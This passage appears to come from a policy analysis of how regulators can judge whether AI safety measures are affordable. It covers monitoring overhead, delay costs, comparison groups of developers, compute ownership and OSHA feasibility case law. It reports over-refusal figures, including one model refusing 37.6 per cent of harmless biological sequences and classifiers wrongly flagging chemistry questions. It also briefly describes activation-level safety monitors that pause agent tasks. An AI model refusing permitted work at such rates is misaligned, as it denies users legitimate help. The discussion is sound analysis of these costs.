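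OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference (running a trained model) that it covers. This overhead varies a lot between workloads. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. Sending everything to the most thorough investigator would presumably use far more compute.

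The 20 per cent is a share of the compute spending that the monitoring covers, not of everything OpenAI spends on compute. The company required the monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) when these involved tools and a model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, a newer model with much stronger hacking skills, it extended the requirement to all inference with tools. The 3 per cent in the invented example would result from a 20 per cent overhead on 15 per cent of a developer's compute spending. If the monitoring had to cover half the spending, the variable cost would rise to 10 per cent, or 3 billion dollars for Large and 8 million for Small. A developer that quotes an overhead should therefore state what it is a percentage of.

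OpenAI will absorb this cost rather than pass it on to customers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Absorbing the cost does not reduce it, and a developer with thinner margins might have to raise its prices instead.

Firms also pay different prices for compute. Fortune (2026), citing a December 2025 report in The Information, puts OpenAI's margin on compute at 70 per cent, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. At that margin, work that a customer buys for 1 million dollars costs OpenAI about 300,000 dollars. If Small used a larger company's model to monitor its own, it would pay the customer's price. The invented example gives all three developers the same 3 per cent, which probably understates Small's cost.

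*Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work. The same share would be 1.5 to 3 billion dollars for Large and 4 to 8 million for Small.

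Chen's figure covers several kinds of work, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of any single measure. In remarks that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company had shifted a lot of compute to both alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring. Research can benefit every later model, whereas monitoring uses compute each time a developer runs a model. An estimate that combines the two would make monitoring look more expensive than it is.

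### Delay and lost sales

A developer that delays a model loses some sales and makes others later. HeadTopics reports that Anthropic is delaying training of its next model by six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using any new model to help build the next. The article also describes an unreleased model as tens of millions of dollars in training costs that the developer cannot yet recoup. The delay does not cause those costs, because the developer has spent the money whether it releases the model in June or in August.

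The cost of a delay comes from profit that the developer loses or receives later, and from paying for idle staff and computers. Suppose a new model would earn Middle 5 million dollars a week after running costs. Holding it back for six weeks would cost at most 30 million dollars in profit, and less if some customers waited. They are less likely to wait if a rival releases something similar. Idle computers may add little, because a developer can often find other work for them. While OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August, it continued smaller training jobs and evaluations.

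Lost profit from delay is mostly a variable cost, since a developer with higher sales has more to lose each week. But a delay can hurt a small firm with one product out of proportion to its revenue, because the firm has nothing else to sell in the meantime.

Developers lose sales when their filters block harmless requests, and how often this happens depends heavily on who their customers are. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers, small models that screen a larger model's inputs and outputs. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of questions in one set of chemistry problems and 26.05 per cent in a harder set, although the paper reports no significant loss of ordinary user traffic. A developer that sells mainly to chemists would therefore have much more to lose than one with a general audience.

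Wrong refusals also vary a great deal between models. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological designs for danger, reports how often three of Anthropic's models refused to deal with a sequence at all:

| Model | Refused among toxins | Refused among harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

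The margins of error for Sonnet and Opus overlap on toxins but are far apart on harmless sequences. Opus may have been about as cautious as Sonnet where caution was useful, while refusing less than a fifth as much harmless work. A developer would be exaggerating if it claimed that safety required refusing 37.6 per cent of harmless work, as Sonnet did.

A refusal rate still has to be converted into lost revenue, and the two can differ because some users rephrase a refused request or move on to another task. If Small earned 20 million dollars a year from chemistry laboratories and lost a fifth of that business, it would lose 4 million dollars, or 4 per cent of its revenue. Large might earn 500 million from laboratories and also lose a fifth, but that 100 million would be only 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

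OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a business runs through OpenAI's API stops. The same false alarm can harm a business customer much more than a ChatGPT user. OpenAI also expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, so multiplying the first month's losses by twelve would give a poor estimate of the annual loss.

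### Savings

A measure can save the developer money by preventing incidents that it would have to investigate and put right. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in was costing OpenAI millions of dollars, including the expense of analysing what its agents had done. A developer can estimate the saving by multiplying the cost of such an incident by the reduction in its probability. If an incident cost 10 million dollars and the measure cut the yearly chance of one from 10 per cent to 5, the developer could expect to save 500,000 dollars a year, which is less than 1 per cent of the 60 million in the invented example.

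Only the developer's own savings should be subtracted from the cost of a measure. A regulator counts the harm prevented to other people as a benefit when weighing cost against risk, so subtracting it from the cost as well would count it twice.

Developers can also save by using the same work for two purposes. OpenAI says its monitoring of customers' use of Astra resembles what it already had for internal use, so it presumably did not have to design the customer system from scratch. A regulator that costed the two systems separately and added the results would overestimate the total.

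### Cheaper substitutes

Costs can fall abruptly when someone finds another way to do the job. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) compared two ways of sorting a model's refusals by type. Using GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main large model, cost about 10 dollars per 1,000 refusals. A simple classifier built on a much smaller model cost about half a cent for the same number, assuming that a suitable chip rented for 3 dollars an hour. Sorting a billion items would therefore cost 10 million dollars with GPT-4o and 5,000 dollars with the classifier.

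The cheap classifier agreed with the majority of human labellers 52.47 per cent of the time, against 52.10 per cent for the best large model in the comparison. It did no worse than the large model, but neither did very well. Mistakes in sorting refusals are also less serious than mistakes in blocking dangerous requests, where a single one can matter. A developer would have to test a cheap filter against people trying to get past it before counting the saving.

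The cheapest filter may not have the lowest total cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, larger classifiers generally made fewer false alarms on chemistry questions while giving the same protection. The sales a developer keeps by blocking fewer legitimate questions can cover the cost of the extra compute. A company might therefore choose the larger classifier if it has many specialist customers but not if it has few.

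Which part of the cost falls also matters. Halving the compute part of the invented measure's cost would save Large 450 million dollars but Small only 1.2 million, leaving Small's cost at 61.2 per cent of its revenue. Halving the fixed part would save each of them 30 million and reduce Small's cost to 32.4 per cent of its revenue. If a supplier built the monitoring and testing tools once, shared the work among many customers, and offered everything in the fixed part for 5 million dollars a year, Small would pay 7.4 million in total, or 7.4 per cent of its revenue.

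A finding that Small cannot afford the measure would be out of date as soon as that supplier opened for business. Regulators should therefore date such findings and record the prices they were based on. A fixed review date would help, since a developer with an exemption has little reason to report that the measure has become cheaper.

### Checking a developer's figures

Developers often count costs they would bear anyway as costs of a new rule. If Large already has to pay for a yearly audit under Illinois law, and the same audit would satisfy the new rule, Large cannot count it as a cost of the new rule. Similarly, if Small already spent 10 million dollars a year on monitoring because its customers insist on it, the package would add 52.4 million to its costs instead of 62.4 million.

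A developer that moves compute from other work to a safety measure gives up some of that work, even if it spends nothing extra. Fortune notes that OpenAI may have analysed the Hugging Face incident with compute from its existing research budget. That would have left less compute for other research. An estimate can include either the price of that compute or the value of the research it would have supported, but it should not include both.

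Someone outside the company should also check whether the spending happened. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new safety team, Superalignment, 20 per cent of the compute it then had. Fortune (2024) reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team never received the promised compute. OpenAI has since supplied the estimate of monitoring overhead and, through Chen, the figure for compute moved to safety. Both figures may be accurate, but a regulator should see usage records before relying on either. Even a developer that isn't resisting a new duty may inflate its figures to look responsible.

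When the records are uncertain, it is more honest to give a range than a single figure. If monitoring might take 1 to 10 per cent of compute spending, the invented measure would cost Large between 360 million and 3.06 billion dollars, but Small only between 60.8 million and 68 million. An auditor with limited time should therefore examine Large's compute records closely, but ask Small why it needs to spend 60 million dollars before monitoring any requests.

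## Choosing the comparison group when a few firms hold most of the compute

The hypothetical package of monitoring, outside tests and audits would take 1.9 per cent of Large's revenue and 62.4 per cent of Small's. Whether "the industry" can afford it depends on which firms the regulator counts. A regulator can easily make that choice by accident if it uses whichever list of firms comes with good figures, because those firms are mostly the biggest.

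### Who belongs to the industry

The widest group is every firm that trains AI models, but the feasibility judgment then depends on how many small firms there are. If 100 more developers exactly like Small entered the market, the total cost of the package would rise from 1.13 billion dollars to 7.37 billion, and the industry's burden (total cost divided by total revenue) from 2.2 to 11.9 per cent, even though nothing would have changed for Large, Middle or Small. Many of the newcomers might also build narrow models, say for reading invoices, that don't need the package.

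A regulator could count only frontier developers, but it would have to decide whether that means the firms with the most compute or the firms with the best models. In the example, a group chosen by compute might contain only Large. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, defines frontier developers to include both the firms with the most compute and poorer ones whose models are competitive worldwide, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Its figures so far cover only five large American developers, because the institute knows the American industry better. A regulator that used those five as the comparison group would leave out the poorer firms, which are the most likely to have trouble paying for a safety measure.

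Choosing firms whose models are similarly capable brings some poor firms back into the comparison group. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had about the same revenue in 2025 as Small. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, put that revenue at 105 million dollars and judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent 16 billion dollars on rented compute in 2025, about 150 times Z.ai's revenue. If Middle's and Small's models were about equally capable and Large's were far ahead, the comparison group for Small would be Middle and Small, and the burden would be 8 per cent.

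Regulators may prefer to compare firms in their own country, whose accounts they can demand, but the result then depends on where developers are based. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a measure could be judged affordable in America but not in China even if the models were equally dangerous. (The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it understates what they can use.) If Small were the only developer in its country, its burden of 62.4 per cent would also be the industry's, and the industry-wide and firm-specific standards would produce the same result. It makes more sense to compare all the developers the rule covers. If it covers every model on sale in the country, the group should include foreign developers who sell there.

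Open-weight developers have the best technical case for separate treatment, since they lose control of a model once they publish it, but they have much less in common financially. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo as the leading American open-weight model, so the group would include both Z.ai and one of the richest companies in the world. Suppose Cedar, from the first example, were the only open-weight developer. Its outside tests would cost 25 per cent of the group's revenue. If Alder then published a model too, the figure would fall to 0.1 per cent, even though Cedar's own revenue had not changed. A more lenient standard for the group would also reward developers for publishing their weights.

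Using the package and the three developers from the last section, the groups give these results:

| Comparison group | Members in the example | Total cost | Total revenue | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | Large, Middle, Small | $1,127.4 million | $52.1 billion | 2.2% |
| Frontier developers, chosen by compute | Large | $960 million | $50 billion | 1.9% |
| Developers with models like Small's | Middle, Small | $167.4 million | $2.1 billion | 8.0% |
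| Developers in Small's country | Small | $62.4 million | $100 million | 62.4% |

The comparison group should usually consist of developers whose models have similar capabilities, because the danger depends more on what a model can do than on who made it or where. But if the question is whether an industry would survive a rule, the group should include every firm the rule would bind.

### Owners, renters and developers

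The companies that own most of the chips are often not the ones that train the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a unit of computing power.

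These owners are still buying compute. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the companies' forecasts of their capital spending for 2026: about 220 billion dollars at Amazon, 195 to 205 billion at Google, 170 billion at Microsoft and 135 to 145 billion at Meta, for a total of 720 to 740 billion. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), planned to spend another 88.1 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Not all of this money goes to AI chips. Of the 78.7 billion dollars that Amazon spent in the third quarter, 51.1 billion went to its cloud division.

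OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five American developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names the main suppliers.

| Developer | Main owners of the chips it uses | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
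|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Its parent, Meta, with some rented | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | Itself, for the most part | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

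The five add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million were in operation worldwide, which would give these developers 38 per cent, though it claims only that they probably had less than half. The rest served purposes such as recommending videos and advertisements, or went to smaller developers and other cloud customers.

OpenAI accounted for about 28 per cent of the compute used by the five leading developers, so compute is less concentrated among them than in the invented example, where Large holds 95 per cent. The large drop in compute is between these five and smaller developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

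If a comparison group includes both owners and renters of compute, its total revenue also counts some money twice. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent one data centre and part of another from xAI for up to 15 billion dollars a year. Anthropic pays this rent out of its revenue from customers, and it becomes revenue for xAI. A regulator who added the two companies' revenues would overestimate the industry's means by the amount of the rent.

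### What an average hides

The three invented developers would together pay 1,127.4 million dollars out of revenue of 52.1 billion, or 2.2 per cent. Their individual burdens are 1.9, 5.3 and 62.4 per cent, which give a simple average of 23.2 per cent and a median of 5.3 per cent. An industry lobbyist could quote 23.2 per cent and a campaigner 2.2 per cent, and both figures would be correct.

The 2.2 per cent is also an average, but it weights each firm by its revenue. Large therefore gets 96 per cent of the weight and Small gets 0.2 per cent. If Small's burden doubled to 124.8 per cent, the industry figure would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. The plain average weights each firm equally, but here it isn't close to any firm's burden. The median is Middle's burden, and would stay at 5.3 per cent however high Small's burden rose.

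With *n* firms, and the same symbols as in the last section, the revenue-weighted figure is:

industry burden = (*n* × *F* + *v* × total compute spending) / total revenue

The formula uses only totals and the number of firms, so it gives the same result however unequally the firms share the compute. If the three firms had equal shares of the same revenue and compute, each would have revenue of 17.4 billion dollars and pay 376 million. The industry would still pay 2.2 per cent of its revenue, but so would each firm, and the package would ruin none of them, whereas with the unequal shares it would ruin one of the three.

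The weighted figure shows only whether the firms could pay if they pooled their money. They don't, so a regulator should publish each firm's burden beside the total, or at least the share of firms whose burden is above some level. In the example, a third of the developers would pay more than 10 per cent of revenue, and that third has a quarter of one per cent of the compute. Someone worried about competition will care that a third of developers face that burden, but their small share of the compute may matter more to someone worried about losing research capacity.

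### When the leaders set the example

A regulator that wants proof that a measure works will usually find it at the largest firms, because they can afford to try things first. OpenAI's monitoring, with its estimated 20 per cent overhead, is good evidence that a developer can monitor agents at scale, but weak evidence that other developers can pay for it. The more concentrated an industry is, the easier it is to assume that a measure that works at the largest firms is affordable for the rest, since there are few other firms to look at.

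The opposite mistake is to conclude that a measure must be impractical because no leader has adopted it. In an industry with five leading developers, a "consensus" might mean the decisions of three boards, each of which saves money if the others also hold back. With fewer firms, it is easier for all of them to wait, even without an agreement. California's reference to "industry-consensus best practices" has this weakness.

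A poor firm's practice is better evidence of what developers can afford than a rich firm's. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A much richer developer could hardly argue that a similar delay was beyond its means, although it might have more sales to lose. The delay also weakens the claim that open-weight developers have no precautions available, since they can take this one before release.

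### Prices, access and scarce chips

A developer that owns its chips has already paid for them, while one that rents from month to month pays the current market price. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly rents on long-term contracts, which probably protect it from such rises until the contracts end.

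Small would have no such protection if it rented compute at the market price. A 30 per cent rise would take its compute bill from 80 to 104 million dollars, more than its revenue, before it had spent anything on safety. The compute part of the package would rise only from 2.4 to 3.1 million. Small could truthfully say that it had no money for the package, although most of the increase in its costs would come from its compute bill.

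Some developers cannot rent the chips even if they have the money. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States tightened its rules on data centres that lend capacity to Chinese firms. Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases as a result, while Bloomberg reported spare capacity in the region. A firm in that position may be unable to carry out a measure that needs a lot of compute at any price, so the price in another market is of little use in judging whether the measure is feasible for that firm.

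A shortage of compute also raises the cost of safety for firms that have plenty of chips. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). When a developer can't rent more compute whenever it wants, monitoring costs it whatever the chips would have earned, instead of only the rent.

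Large earns 50 billion dollars in revenue with 30 billion of compute, or about 1.67 dollars for each dollar of compute. If it had to take 900 million dollars' worth of compute away from customers, it might lose 1.5 billion in sales, and the package would cost 3.1 per cent of its revenue instead of 1.9. That estimate is probably too high, because Large would cut its least profitable work first. For Small, the same calculation raises the burden only from 62.4 to 63 per cent. It is therefore mainly the big firms that can argue that scarce compute adds to their burden, and their argument weakens as they build more data centres. It is also weaker when a firm's own purchases caused the shortage.

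### What cloud companies could supply

A cloud company could be the shared supplier that would lower Small's fixed cost, and it might also monitor models that their own developers cannot. The largest clouds all run open-weight models for customers, and a cloud company could in principle check the requests sent to models on its machines, even if the original developer never sees them. It could not check requests to a model that people run on their own computers.

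Companies that host open-weight models can handle a very large amount of use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for its customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A measure that looks infeasible for an open-weight developer may therefore be feasible for the companies that host its model, and the regulator should include them when it asks who could take it.

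But a cloud company can also refuse to provide safety tools. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build large models of their own, so a small developer may depend on a competitor for these tools. The cloud company could keep its best monitoring for its own models, or charge more for it than the small developer can afford. The small developer would then be unable to adopt the safety measure because of another firm's decision, and a regulator could remove that obstacle by requiring the cloud company to offer the service on fair terms.

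### Parents and investors

A small developer may have a rich parent company. Suppose Small belonged to a company with revenue of 10 billion dollars a year. The package would cost 62.4 per cent of Small's revenue, but 0.6 per cent of its parent's. If regulators looked only at Small's accounts, large companies would have a reason to put their riskiest models in poor subsidiaries. A parent can also make a subsidiary look poor, for example by charging it a high price for compute. California avoids some of these problems by counting affiliates' revenue towards its threshold.

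Counting all of the parent company's compute, on the other hand, overstates what the developer can use. About half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly less than half of the company's total. DeepMind could not take all the rest, because Google has promised much of it to customers. But within those limits, Google decides how much DeepMind gets. If DeepMind lacked the compute for a safety measure because Google preferred to use it on advertising, Google would be unwilling rather than unable to provide it.

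A parent company's current cash flow is a poor guide to what it can pay. Fitzgerald reports that Google had negative free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of 9.1 billion dollars in the third quarter because it was building so much. Yet its parent company, Alphabet, planned to raise 85 billion dollars by selling securities, according to Finance.ua. If Alphabet can raise that much for data centres, it could presumably pay for an audit.

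Investors' money is harder to count, since most investors have no duty to put in more. A regulator can reasonably include funds that investors have already committed, and ask what the developer has raised for other purposes. OpenAI committed to spend about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so its 2025 accounts would badly understate what it could pay for in 2026. If Small raised 200 million dollars for a new training run, it could hardly say that nobody would fund 62.4 million dollars of safety work, unless it had asked investors and they had refused.

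### Whether little compute means little risk

Exempting firms with little compute seems harmless if they also pose little risk, and there is some reason to think they do. A developer with few chips can run few copies of its model and so serve fewer users. If its models trail the frontier, other people also have time to prepare, for instance by fixing software weaknesses that the leading models have already found.

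Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so the time to prepare is short. Raschka measured the lag by finding the first public closed model to reach an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both methods can miss unreleased closed models, so the true lag behind the frontier may be longer.

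Comparisons by country give longer lags. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The gap may now be growing, and Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months. But forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks. Amodei was not necessarily wrong, since those benchmarks may not have measured the skills he had in mind.

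Compute is a weak guide to capability. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch's index, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Training Kimi took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations and training Grok about 5 × 10^26, or 86 times as many. The Grok figure is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Kimi would have needed only about a ninth of Grok's compute. Kimi's training compute is also below the thresholds in the EU's and California's laws.

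A developer can get more capability from less compute through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the research and training, and the second developer gets part of the result for the price of querying the model. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with all three, and Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

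If distillation even partly explains a model's capability, the developer's own compute leaves out some of the work behind the model. A developer that distils another's model also need not copy its safeguards. Better defences against distillation would make compute a more reliable sign of capability, which is a reason to review any exemption for small developers as those defences change. Once a developer publishes its weights, other people supply the computers to run the model, so the developer's small stock of chips no longer limits how widely people use it.

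A regulator that groups developers by capability has to decide how far behind a model can be and still count as similar. On December 3, a six-month limit would have included both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, though Ergo by less than a week. A three-month limit would have excluded both, Kimi by two days. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, so it would have fallen outside the three-month limit within a month of release, though the model had not changed. Since nobody can take back published weights, the lag on the day of release is the better one to use.

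## Testing feasibility against the industry as a whole

Once a regulator has chosen a comparison group, it has to decide how much cost the group can bear. The most developed test for this comes from American workplace health law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor, acting through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), to limit toxic substances so that no employee suffers "material impairment of health", but only "to the extent feasible". Employers have sued OSHA for requiring too much under that phrase and unions for requiring too little, and the courts' rulings in these cases together form an industry-wide standard.

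### The cotton dust case

Breathing cotton dust can cause byssinosis, or brown lung, which in its severe form leaves people permanently short of breath. At least 35,000 employed and retired American mill workers, about one in 12, had the most disabling form in 1978. That year OSHA cut the permitted amount of dust, setting a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air for making yarn. Cotton companies sued, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the rule's costs and its benefits.

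The textile manufacturers lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). The majority gave "feasible" its dictionary meaning, "capable of being done". It reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. OSHA therefore did not have to do a cost-benefit analysis, and could not use one to justify a weaker limit.

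This reasoning depends on the wording of the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court listed other laws in which Congress had clearly called for comparing costs and benefits, and noted that Congress had sometimes used the phrase "unreasonable risk" to mean a general balancing of the two. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act used similar words, so a court that followed this reading would probably have applied a proportionality test to them. Legislators who want an industry-wide test for AI would do better to write "to the extent feasible" and ideally say whose means count.

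Under the American test, the size of the harm still matters, but mainly when OSHA decides whether to regulate. In a case the year before, a plurality of the justices had concluded that OSHA must find a significant risk before it regulates. OSHA had good data on cotton dust. At 500 micrograms, the limit the industry proposed for yarn, about 25 per cent of workers would have had at least mild byssinosis, compared with 12.7 per cent at 200. The Court also suggested that if one respirator protected a worker as well as five, OSHA might not be allowed to insist on five, even if every mill could afford them.

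OSHA put the industry's cost at 656.5 million dollars: 543 million for ventilation and other engineering in textile mills, 75 million for seed processing, 31.5 million for waste processing, and 7 million for monitoring, medical checks and similar duties. The 543 million estimate came from the industry's own witnesses, two employees of companies that made dust-control equipment, and was based on a looser limit than the final one for some operations. OSHA still used it because it thought the witnesses had overestimated in other ways, for example by ignoring the new machines that mills were already buying, and that the errors would roughly cancel out.

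Justice Potter Stewart dissented because no study had estimated the cost of the rule OSHA adopted. He had a point, but the majority had two reasonable answers. The industry had held back data that OSHA needed for a better estimate. And the Research Triangle Institute, which OSHA had hired, found that the industry could survive a stricter proposal costing 2.7 billion dollars, more than four times OSHA's estimate for the adopted rule. An AI regulator with poor data could likewise price a measure at the top of the plausible range and check whether the industry would survive that cost.

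### Which firms may fail

The appeal courts had already considered whether a feasible rule could put a company out of business. In 1972 the Secretary of Labor decided to cut the permitted concentration of asbestos fibres from five per millilitre of air to two, but gave employers four years to comply. Unions sued, arguing that he should not have considered the employers' costs. McGowan (1974), in *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson*, ruled that he could consider them. The judge wrote that a prohibitively expensive rule is not "feasible" in ordinary speech, and that Congress did not seem to have wanted to protect employees by putting their employers out of business.

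McGowan didn't want this to become an excuse, however. A rule could still be feasible if it burdened employers financially and reduced their profits. It could even put an employer out of business if that employer had lagged behind the rest of its industry in protecting workers and so couldn't afford to catch up in time. McGowan thought the problem became more pressing as more firms got into difficulty. If only a few leading firms could comply quickly, the regulator might have to delay the rule to avoid concentrating the industry in their hands. It could also consider whether the industry would lose business to imports or substitutes.

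Cedar, the small developer that cannot pay 10 million dollars for outside tests, does not quite match this description. McGowan had in mind an employer that was short of money because it had neglected safety, whereas Cedar is simply small. Later wording covers both kinds of firm. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that courts require OSHA to make a reasonable estimate of the costs and show that they probably won't threaten "the existence or competitive structure of an industry". A rule can pass this test even if it means "disaster for some marginal firms". In the cotton case, OSHA expected some marginal employers to close rather than comply, and the Supreme Court let its finding of feasibility stand.

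Judges check that OSHA has justified a rule for each industry. McGowan sent back the single deadline for asbestos because some industries seemed able to comply much sooner than others, and the Secretary had not explained why they should all have four years. He was more doubtful that separate deadlines for each employer within an industry would be practical. In the cotton case, an appeal court sent back the part of the rule on cottonseed oil because OSHA had not shown that this industry could afford it. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), the same court upheld most of a rule on lead but, as OSHA (1981) acknowledged, found the evidence or reasoning on feasibility inadequate in part.

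The Supreme Court did not decide whether a rule that threatened an industry's long-term profitability and competitiveness could still be feasible. It did not have to, because OSHA had found that cotton companies would remain profitable and competitive in the long run.

### Requiring technology that nobody uses yet

The lead case is also the main authority for technology-forcing, or setting a requirement that firms can meet only by developing or adopting new methods. OSHA proposed a limit of 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre but adopted 50, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980). The court accepted technology that was not yet in use, provided that someone had conceived it and that it was "reasonably capable of experimental refinement and distribution" before the deadline. OSHA may therefore set a limit that no firm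 has yet achieved.

OSHA rarely seems to go that far. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* examines four of the agency's rules, on cadmium, butadiene, chromium and silica, and finds that in practice OSHA relies on controls that are well known, easy to obtain and already in some use. This is partly because OSHA must support its findings with substantial evidence if someone sues, and it learns what is possible mostly by visiting workplaces and surveying firms, which shows what they do now.

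This caution can leave a lot of risk in place. OSHA proposed a chromium limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre but settled on 5, because too many operations could not reach 1 without putting workers in respirators. It estimated that 45 years of exposure at 5 micrograms would still cause 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers.

An AI regulator that only surveyed developers would have the same difficulty. It would learn about the monitoring they already run but little about what they could build in three years. To force new technology, it would need separate evidence, such as a working prototype from a university or a trial it funded. A safeguard that still works after strangers retrain a published model might count as feasible, but only if researchers could show that a prototype was likely to be ready by the deadline.

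### The regulator's procedure

Put together, the rulings and OSHA's practice give a regulator these steps:

1. List the industries the rule would affect, and examine each one separately.
2. Identify the available controls. OSHA considers a limit technologically feasible if engineering and changes in working practice can achieve it in most operations most of the time.
3. Estimate what it would cost each industry to comply.
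4. Compare the cost with the industry's revenue and profit. OSHA presumes that a limit is economically feasible if it costs less than 1 per cent of revenue and less than 10 per cent of profit.
5. Study the industries above either line more closely, including how far they could raise prices before losing customers and how much their costs and prices have varied in the past.
6. Consider what would happen to competition, such as whether a few large firms would take over the industry or foreign firms would take its customers.

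The butadiene rule was an easy case. In the affected industries, its cost ranged from less than 0.005 to 0.44 per cent of revenue and never reached 10 per cent of profit. OSHA concluded that even marginal firms would survive.

The chromium rule was harder to assess, because compliance would have cost nine industries more than 1 per cent of revenue and 22 more than 10 per cent of profit. OSHA found that in many of them the expensive work, such as occasional welding or plating, was a sideline that firms could drop. Only six industries depended on chromium, and after a more detailed analysis OSHA decided that they could afford the rule too. A regulator can therefore use the screens to decide where to look, but exceeding one does not prove that a measure is infeasible.

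OSHA's cadmium rule gave workers in every industry the same protection but let some industries provide it differently. Where meeting the usual limit for workplace air would have cost an industry 20 per cent of its profit or more, OSHA allowed a looser limit but required employers to provide respirators, so that workers breathed in no more cadmium than those in other industries. A similar AI rule might excuse a small developer from round-the-clock monitoring if the developer switched off the functions that made the monitoring necessary.

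### Applying the procedure to three developers

The package of monitoring, outside tests and audits would cost Large, Middle and Small 1.13 billion dollars a year, or 2.2 per cent of their combined revenue, which is more than twice the first screen's limit. To pass the second screen, they would need combined profits of at least 11.3 billion dollars, or about 22 per cent of revenue. They have 20.5 billion left after paying for compute, but that has to cover staff and all other expenses. The regulator should therefore look more closely.

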